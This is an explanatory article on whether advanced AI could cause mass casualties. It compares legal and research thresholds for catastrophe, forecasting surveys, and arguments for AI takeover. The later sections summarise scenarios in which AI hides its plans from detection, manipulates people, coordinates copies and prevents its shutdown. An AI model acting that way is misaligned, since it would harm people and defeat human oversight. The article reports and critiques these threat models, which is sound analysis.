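# Mass-casualty capability of advanced AI: could a capable enough system kill very large numbers of people?

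## The claim and its terms

Mass-casualty capability is the power of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to kill very large numbers of people. The claim under debate is that a capable enough system could do this if it, or someone using it, tried. Some researchers think this capability alone is grounds for concern, whatever anyone now intends. Others reply that the danger depends on who wants the deaths, what the system can reach and the setting in which it runs. Laws and forecasters use different thresholds for "very large", and "could" is harder to define.

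### Three readings of "could"

On one reading, the AI acts on its own, and people who have this in mind are usually thinking of an AI agent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an agent as a system that can use tools and work through complex tasks in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. An agent pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it might kill people because they stood in the way. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, keep to this reading in their review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophe. They discuss dangers supposedly intrinsic to certain kinds of AI and leave out human error and malicious misuse.

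The claim can also mean that a person wants the deaths and the AI helps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. The danger then depends on how much the AI adds to what the same person could have managed with a library and a search engine. Researchers call that addition uplift.

An automated process can also kill people without anyone intending their deaths. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) study hypothetical cases of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, and ask whether each involves an intent to kill. In their example without intent, firms hand their correspondence to language models and then their labour to robots. Robots gain legal rights and eventually become the main producers and customers.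 Covering farmland with solar panels now earns more than farming it, so food runs short and most of the remaining people starve. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. The example doesn't fit its category perfectly, because the machines also kill some human protesters "as pests", which seems intentional, but most of the deaths come from starvation as a side effect of business.

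*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes a similar division. Its four causes of catastrophe are malicious use, rogue AIs, competitive races that push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, and accidents inside the organisations that build AI. Malicious use involves a person helped by an AI, while a rogue AI acts on its own. Deaths from races and accidents would mostly be unintended, although a race may also give someone who intends to kill access to a dangerous system.

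Public arguments often conflate these readings. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as including in that range both the risk of a fault in the model and the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations and nation states. The range therefore does not isolate the probability that an AI turns on humanity, or the danger that would remain if every model behaved just as its developers wished, and it is not an estimate of deaths.

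### Capability, intent and access

An airline pilot can kill several hundred people on any working day. She has the capability, because knowing how to fly the aircraft means knowing how to crash it, and she has the access, because the airline puts her at the controls. Passengers still board because pilots almost never have the intent to kill them.

*Capability* is what a system could bring about if it, or someone using it, tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, on which a machine-learning system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes lucky accidents, and "tried" attributes no wish to the machine, since the definition concerns only what would happen given an attempt. The same framework separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance,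 which is successfully displaying it. An AI system may be able to do something it has never done, which is one reason why a clean record is only limited evidence that it lacks a capability.

The *ceiling of harm* is the largest number of deaths that a capability could cause if both intent and access were present. The aircraft roughly limits the pilot's ceiling to the people on board and any on the ground below. AI has no obvious physical limit of this kind, and much of the dispute is about whether its ceiling is thousands of deaths, billions, or everyone.

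*Intent* is an aim to kill. A person, a group or a state can have one, and perhaps an AI system can too, though it is disputed whether future systems will have goals in the relevant sense. Bales and colleagues present both sides. Developers may deliberately build systems that competently pursue goals because they would be very useful, or training may produce such systems without developers intending it. But the researcher Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI without such goals is both possible and desirable.

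*Propensity* is how often a system acts harmfully in given circumstances. Measuring it doesn't require settling whether the system has aims. An air-safety investigator can count deliberate crashes per million flights without a theory of the pilot's mind, and researchers can count a machine's harmful actions in the same way.

Researchers have begun to measure propensity separately from capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a mathematical model for doing this and tests it on four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies predictably affected task performance. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), extends the method to more traits and describes how a tester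 can use system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to move a model up and down a scale from −3 to +3. These results support the view that two systems able to do the same things may behave differently, but they are not evidence about mass killing, which is far removed from traits such as introversion. If a few lines of instruction can shift a tendency, a propensity measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

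*Access* covers the tools, materials, permissions and physical systems that a user or an AI can actually use. A retired pilot travelling as a passenger has the capability to crash the aircraft but no access to the controls. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that identical AI models can carry different risks, because one copy may run in an isolated test environment while another talks to users, operates tools and feeds into important decisions. They add that even a system confined to text can affect the world indirectly when people act on its advice.

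*Deployment context* is everything around the system: its users, safeguards and connections, and the institutions in which it runs. The pilot works beside a second pilot, under air traffic control, for an airline that checks her health and training. If she flies alone in a small private aeroplane, she is just as skilled, but most of those checks are gone and far fewer people are at risk.

The example also covers unintended harm, since a pilot who misreads her instruments can kill as many people as one who means to. The comparison fails in one important respect. Airlines examine pilots individually, and one pilot's error doesn't mean the others will make it, but a developer can run many copies of the same model. Sienicki and Sienicki note that deployments built on a shared model may share its weaknesses, so a single fault could appear in many places at once. They also warn against counting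 copies as if each were a competent and well-coordinated worker.

### Models, misalignment and superintelligence

A *model* is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction or a piece of text. Today's models have usually learned from data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI *system*, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use. Much of a system's capability comes from the model, but its access comes almost entirely from the other parts.

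*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It can be harmless. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and the agent also developed the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The paper cites the gap between such cases and catastrophe as a reason for scepticism. Definitions of misalignment share only the requirement that goals or behaviour be unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. An argument that misaligned agents will disempower humanity must also establish that the agents would count at least some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than they should.

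*Superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The claim about mass killing concerns a "capable enough" AI, which is a different and possibly much lower bar. Bales and colleagues suggest that "supercapability" would be a better word even for the systems that worry philosophers most, because those systems would need skill at the tasks that bring power, but not consciousness or humanlike desires. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) called it conceivable that AI could lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence.

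### Where the concern came from

The worry is about as old as the computer. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that a machine that can think might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing imagined that people might control such machines by switching off the power at strategic moments. He predicted that the species would "feel greatly humbled", not that people would die.

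Discussion usually starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the mathematician Irving John Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage with this proviso, which later readers emphasized. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine soon, though people now remember Good for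 warning of the danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the proviso his main subject. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered what a far more capable system might do if its goals differed from ours. As Bales and colleagues summarise the argument, such a system could disempower people to stop them from interfering, or take over resources they depend on, without hating them. The argument gave a reason why a machine might harm people on a vast scale, which Turing and Good had not done.

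The idea reached a much wider public in May 2023 through a one-sentence statement. According to the text in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to a preamble, the statement was short because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and a short text might open up discussion. The statement doesn't specify how extinction would come about, so signatories could have had in mind a rogue AI, a person using AI to kill,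 or an economy that stops feeding people.

By 2026, official reports covered the subject and drew the same distinctions. Governments started the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the 2026 edition. Bengio, who chaired it, and his colleagues discuss biological and chemical misuse in one chapter and loss of control over AI systems in another. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, on risk management, singles out AI agents as a rapidly growing source of risk.

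### Two places to begin

One camp starts with capability and asks how much harm a system could do. If the answer is very high, they consider that reason enough to worry, because they do not trust that intent and access will stay absent. Bales and colleagues give several reasons for this distrust. Misaligned behaviour may be hard to foresee before deployment, and a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous afterwards. Competition between companies and between states rewards speed. People may also hand over power voluntarily because the systems do the job well, as when an army gives AI control of its drones. The acceptable risk also depends on how many people could die. People fly even though a pilot could kill a few hundred passengers, because pilots almost never do, but "almost never" may not be good enough when billions could die.

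The other camp starts with intent, access and context. Sienicki and Sienicki deny that advanced intelligence leads directly to human extinction. They argue that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how an ability becomes an action, why the action spreads, and why every safeguard along the way fails. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. On this view, the pilot is typical. Many people could kill large numbers of others but do not, so their abilities alone are a poor measure of the danger they pose.

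The level of worry does not separate these camps. Bengio signed the extinction statement, and Sienicki and Sienicki wrote their analysis because they think the worst outcomes deserve examination. Those who argue from capability also differ widely among themselves. Bales and colleagues describe a small, vocal group who consider extinction the default outcome of advanced AI, and others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth preventing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%.

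The camps look for different evidence. A convincing test showing that a model could not help with a mass killing, even when testers pushed it to try, would largely reassure the first camp about that model. The second camp would also want to know who can use the model, what it is connected to and who is monitoring it, and might accept good answers even if the model had failed the test.

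## How many deaths count as a catastrophe

California law treats an AI risk as catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people. A 2022 forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The tournament's threshold is about 16 million times as high, so a probability estimated under one definition doesn't apply to the other.

### Fifty people

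California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

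All the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

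An incident can meet this definition without killing anyone, since 51 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage is enough. Yet some very large numbers of deaths fall outside it. In Critch and Tsimerman's solar-panel famine, for example, it is hard to identify a single incident. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, however many people that might kill. It brings in the idea of uplift by excluding information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

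A loss of control of a frontier model that kills or injures even one person is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The threshold of fifty determines which risks companies must assess and plan for in advance.

New York began with a higher number of casualties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary of the original act, gives the threshold for "critical harms" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's approach, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the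 threshold at "more than fifty people" and adopts California's three kinds of conduct and its exclusions. The lower number came with an effort to make the two laws match, so it isn't evidence that legislators had come to think AI more dangerous. California's legislative findings don't explain the choice of fifty.

Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. The enacted law, *Public Act 104-0538*, again sets the threshold at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois law and New York's amended act both take effect on January 1, 2027.

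### Thousands, millions, or no number

OpenAI uses a higher threshold. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy it uses to decide which capabilities need stronger safeguards. The second version, from April 2025, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people could count as a catastrophe under California's law but would not be severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

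The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, without a count of deaths. The term is central to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), four systemic risks are always on a signatory's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is included even though it might not kill anybody. Developers have to use judgement about other risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists features that the Code uses to guide the choice, among them significant impact, high speed, a tendency to cascade, and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. *Safety Security Framework*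 (2025), a sample company policy from the evaluation group METR, describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause "large-scale harm" to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

Researchers tend to reserve "catastrophic" for much larger harms than the laws do. Chin uses it for widespread and significant harm "such as several million fatalities", or for severe disruption of the global social and political order. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave their respondents a five-level scale on which catastrophic harm starts above a million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The middle level, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties, so a disaster just large enough to be catastrophic under California law would be two levels below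 catastrophic on this scale.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had two cut-offs. A catastrophe was the death of at least a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction more strictly, as the disappearance of every living member of the species.

| Definition | Term | People | Other ways to qualify |
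|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage |
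| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No number | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2) | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm |
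| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million dead, as an example | Severe disruption of the global order |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Catastrophe | At least 10% of humanity dead within five years | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | None |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Human extinction | Everyone | None |

The financial thresholds do not rise in proportion to the death thresholds. California equates $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million each, while Saeri and colleagues equate $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 each. On the Saeri scale, a respondent who thinks about financial losses will therefore choose "catastrophic" at a much lower level of harm than one who thinks about deaths. The researchers had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks in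 question cause more damage than that every year.

### From fifty to eight billion

The thresholds in the table range from California's 50 deaths to the death of all of the roughly eight billion people alive, a factor of about 160 million. A million deaths is 20,000 times California's threshold, and the tournament's catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is 800 times larger again. The last step, from a tenth of humanity to all of it, is only a factor of ten, though it may well be the hardest.

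Suppose a careful test shows that a model could help a person kill 50 people. That result would matter a great deal to a legislator in Illinois, but it would be very little evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. An event that kills 50 people is over before most of the world has heard of it, so it never has to get past a closed border, a mobilised government or a population that knows what is happening and is trying to survive. Conversely, a proof that AI could never kill everyone would be welcome, but it would leave open whether AI could kill 50 people, or 50 million.

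The number of deaths does not always grow in proportion to the effort of whoever causes them. An epidemic spreads without further help from its source, so a capability that looks modest could cause a very large number of deaths. A system therefore may not have to advance through the levels in the table one at a time. This doesn't show that a system could kill everyone, since even a harm that spreads by itself would have to reach every person.

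### Extinction and disempowerment

People live on every continent and on remote islands, under different governments and with different food supplies. A disaster that kills people in one place may spare those in another, and the initial survivors can change how they live. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that financial collapse, regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster does not by itself imply extinction. Anyone arguing for extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. An event that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and the research organisation RAND has used similar arithmetic to question extinction scenarios.

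A catastrophe differs from worse outcomes in that people can recover from it. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a path to extinction stops at catastrophe if enough people and enough knowledge survive to rebuild, even if the new society doesn't resemble the present one. They define irreversible collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, which some humans may survive. A population that can no longer reproduce is also not yet extinct, so anyone who argues that infertility would lead to extinction has to state the biological and technological assumptions that connect the two.

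Deaths are a poor measure of permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that people might survive, and even prosper, in that condition. It could also happen without a disaster, as people hand over one important decision after another and gradually lose the ability to take them back.

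Disempowerment in this sense requires people to hand over decisions and permanently lose the option to change that arrangement. A hospital that lets software schedule its operating theatres has delegated authority, but it can still switch to other software or return to paper. It is hard to see how anyone living through disempowerment could be sure that the loss was permanent. A catastrophe under the tournament's definition, by contrast, would be visible in the death registers.

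The three outcomes therefore do not always occur together. A war that killed four billion people would be the worst event in history, but on these definitions it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A peaceful, permanent transfer of control to machines would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. When a survey question covers both extinction and disempowerment, respondents give a single estimate for events that may have little in common.

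### How the estimates move with the question

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament best shows how changing the cut-off affects forecasts, because the same people answered for both cut-offs. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. They finished in October, a month before ChatGPT was released, so the figures are dated.

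In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The stricter threshold lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of between five and six, and the experts' by a factor of four. The choice of respondent mattered just as much, since experts gave catastrophe more than five times the probability that superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for "roughly a 3% chance" of human extinction from AI this century, which is the experts' estimate and omits the superforecasters' much lower one.

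The institute later tested whether discussion would close the gap. It brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, and asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. After many hours of discussion, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups used the same definition, so the cut-off explains none of this difference.

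The wording of a question can change people's estimates even when the outcome stays the same. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of a question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. Another version, put to different respondents, asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. An outcome cannot be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause, so at least part of the difference must come from how people react to the description. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

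The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, then revise their answers. It ran three rounds from September to November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and from universities, companies, governments and civil society. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. For each of 24 risks, the experts who said they knew about it divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

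If organisations and governments carry on as they are, these experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% from the concentration of power and 12.8% from false information. Their average estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the first two figures fell to 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

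The experts were rating harm in ten areas at once, only one of which was physical harm, and a loss of $100 billion was enough to reach the top level, so it would be wrong to report this as a one-in-five chance that AI kills a million people by 2030. The 12.8% for false information is easier to understand as a forecast of damage to democratic institutions, and makes little sense as a forecast of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have fixed on one kind of harm, perhaps because money is easy to count, and may have pictured quite different events. They also admit that the harms grouped at one level may not be equally bad, since a worldwide authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Readers also can't add the percentages together, because several of the risks could come true in a single event. The study did not ask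 how likely at least one catastrophe was.

The tournament's participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, depending on the group. The Delphi study's highest figure is about 60 times the top of that range. Saeri and colleagues point to their lower threshold of one million deaths rather than 800 million, which must explain some of the gap. But the Delphi panel also counted financial losses and lost freedoms, answered three years later, and was made up of people who work on AI risk. Nobody has asked both groups about both thresholds at the same time, so how much each of these differences contributes is unknown.

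### Forecasts that no one can check

Superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they have no such record on extinction by 2100. If humanity survives the century, that outcome will be compatible with forecasts of 0.38%, 3% and even 20%, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check. A critic can reasonably say that a number like 0.38% seems precise because readers associate it with forecasts that are eventually checked.

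Saeri and colleagues concede much of this about their own study. Their experts specialize in AI risk but have no demonstrated skill at prediction, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks such as misalignment, which have no history from which to take a base rate. Saeri and colleagues defend their choice of specialists by arguing that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They write that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". On that reading, the study is better evidence about which risks experts rank highest than about how likely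 any of them is.

The tournament's organisers could not reward accuracy about 2100, so they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to study the arguments, but it cannot expose a mistake that everybody shares. The organisers also asked questions that would resolve within a few years, hoping the results would show whose judgement to trust on the rest. When the institute scored the questions that had resolved by 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated the progress of AI and that neither was clearly more accurate overall. These results therefore gave no good reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

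## The argument that AI could overpower humanity

The boldest arguments behind the disputed forecasts conclude that AI could overpower all of humanity at once. Holden Karnofsky makes one such argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so defeat need not mean extinction.

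Before discussing motives, Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. He thinks the AI could win even if it were no cleverer than people, because there could be so many copies of it. Other writers expect the AI to win because it would be far cleverer than people.

### A far cleverer opponent

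The older argument comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As Karnofsky summarises it, a vastly more intelligent system might have "cognitive superpowers". It could break into software across the world, manipulate people, and make a fortune for itself or its human allies. It could plan better than people and hold back from any attempt to overpower them that they might detect. It could develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build but strong enough to defeat armies. It could also do its own AI research to produce a still better system, which would have the other powers.

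Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make a similar argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that intelligence made humans the dominant species and that a greater intelligence would displace them. The AI would start as software, but it could get people to act for it, gain leverage through the computer systems that societies depend on, and eventually control machines directly.

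Together these writers offer an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A much more intelligent party can overpower a less intelligent one, as humans did with other animals.
2. People can build an AI that is much more intelligent than they are, and that plans, invents and persuades far better.
3. Such an AI could turn its plans and inventions into physical force.
4. Neither people nor other AI systems could stop it in time.
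5. Therefore, if it tried to overpower humanity, it would succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how an AI would overpower humanity. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a strong chess program. People can be confident that it will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, says the book's story isn't a prediction. Each added detail makes a particular path less likely, but many paths may lead to the same outcome.

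This is a fair answer to a critic who finds a flaw in one scenario, but it leaves little to examine except the premises, which the chess comparison only partly supports. Stockfish starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent, both sides know the rules, and people trust it because it has won a great many games. An AI that turned on humanity might start with no territory, army or power station of its own, and nobody has seen such a contest. Even a very strong chess program can lose if it starts without its queen, so the argument needs some reason to think that intelligence could make up for a very large material disadvantage.

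Yudkowsky and Soares offer one real case of software gaining resources. AI Frontiers reports that a language model with an account on the social network X came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations from its audience, after it asked for money to hire a server. The case shows that people will give money to a program, but it is weak evidence that they would help one overthrow their own governments, since a donation costs the giver little and threatens nobody.

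In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also think that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity. Such an AI could copy itself almost at once, whereas a human takes about 20 years to grow up. It could also think faster and work without breaks. These advantages don't depend on superintelligence, and Karnofsky bases his own argument on one of them.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

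Karnofsky's argument also has four premises:

1. Developers will build an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. The amount of computing that went into training it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
3. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, until they rivalled humanity in numbers and resources.
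4. The copies would coordinate, and could find ways to prevent people from shutting them down.
5. Therefore, if they tried to overpower humanity, they could succeed.

The second premise depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing a transformative AI would need. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year each.

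Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at 65% of 7.9 billion, or about 5 billion people. The copies would equal about 6% of that, within the 5–10% range he gives. They would outnumber the employees of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one, and the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. The same machines could run about 300 million copies if it took a year, or about 100 million if it took three. But a copy can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so each copy would work as many hours as about four people. Karnofsky leaves this advantage out when he compares the number of copies with the number of people.

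The number of copies is very sensitive to both the computing needed to run each one and the size of the training run. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and with her figure the computing used for the same training run could run 30 million copies. He adds that her central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his, though at a later date. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's cut-off for a frontier model, uses only enough computing to run about 32,000 copies at Karnofsky's figure. His estimate of hundreds of millions therefore depends on the assumption that human-level AI needs a training run 10,000 times larger. If developers reached human level with much less computing, the number of copies would depend on how much hardware they owned or could rent, and the size of the training run would be a poor guide to it.

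### The copies that exist now

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Karnofsky's 300 million is 10,000 times as many, or a little over 13 doublings.

The comparison shows that a single company already runs several times more AI agents than most firms have human staff, but it can't be used to judge how close Anthropic is to Karnofsky's scenario. The 30,000 figure covers only agents in use on one platform. It excludes agents run by the company's customers and doesn't measure how many the hardware could support. More importantly, Karnofsky's copies can do whatever a remote worker can do, while Anthropic said that its model Claude was not operating fully autonomously in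 any part of the work it measured. The figure is close to the 32,000 copies calculated above only by coincidence, since that number is a ratio of two amounts of computing, not a count of working agents.

An estimate of capacity is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output equalled the thinking of 80 million people. But on a set of timed software tasks, the model GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence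 interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers are equivalent to humans only on tasks that AI could already do.

Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain and got only about 100,000 workers, 70 times fewer than its estimate of 7 million. Karnofsky's calculation resembles the brain method, because he divides a quantity of computing by the amount he assumes is needed to run one human-like mind, so his result could easily be wrong by as much. A later Epoch AI article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, puts OpenAI's hardware at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, whereas the earlier estimate assumed 1.1 million. If nothing else had changed, the newer figure would raise the estimate of 7 million digital workers to about 11 million.

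Copies might also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be using 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. In hours of thinking, they would equal 50 million people. The forecasters expect very fast progress, and their projection depends on large efficiency gains that might not arrive on time.

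These numbers make it plausible that one company could run millions of human-level AIs soon after it built the first. Running billions would be harder. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. A company could instead take a larger share of existing hardware, since most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, or it could reduce the computing power each copy needs. Karnofsky relies on both kinds of growth, and he is probably right that a large population of AI researchers would find ways to run each copy on less computing power, though how much less is a guess.

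### Whether intelligence brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a more intelligent party automatically becomes the more powerful one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that humans owe this ability to technology. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI, like other technology, increases human power, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

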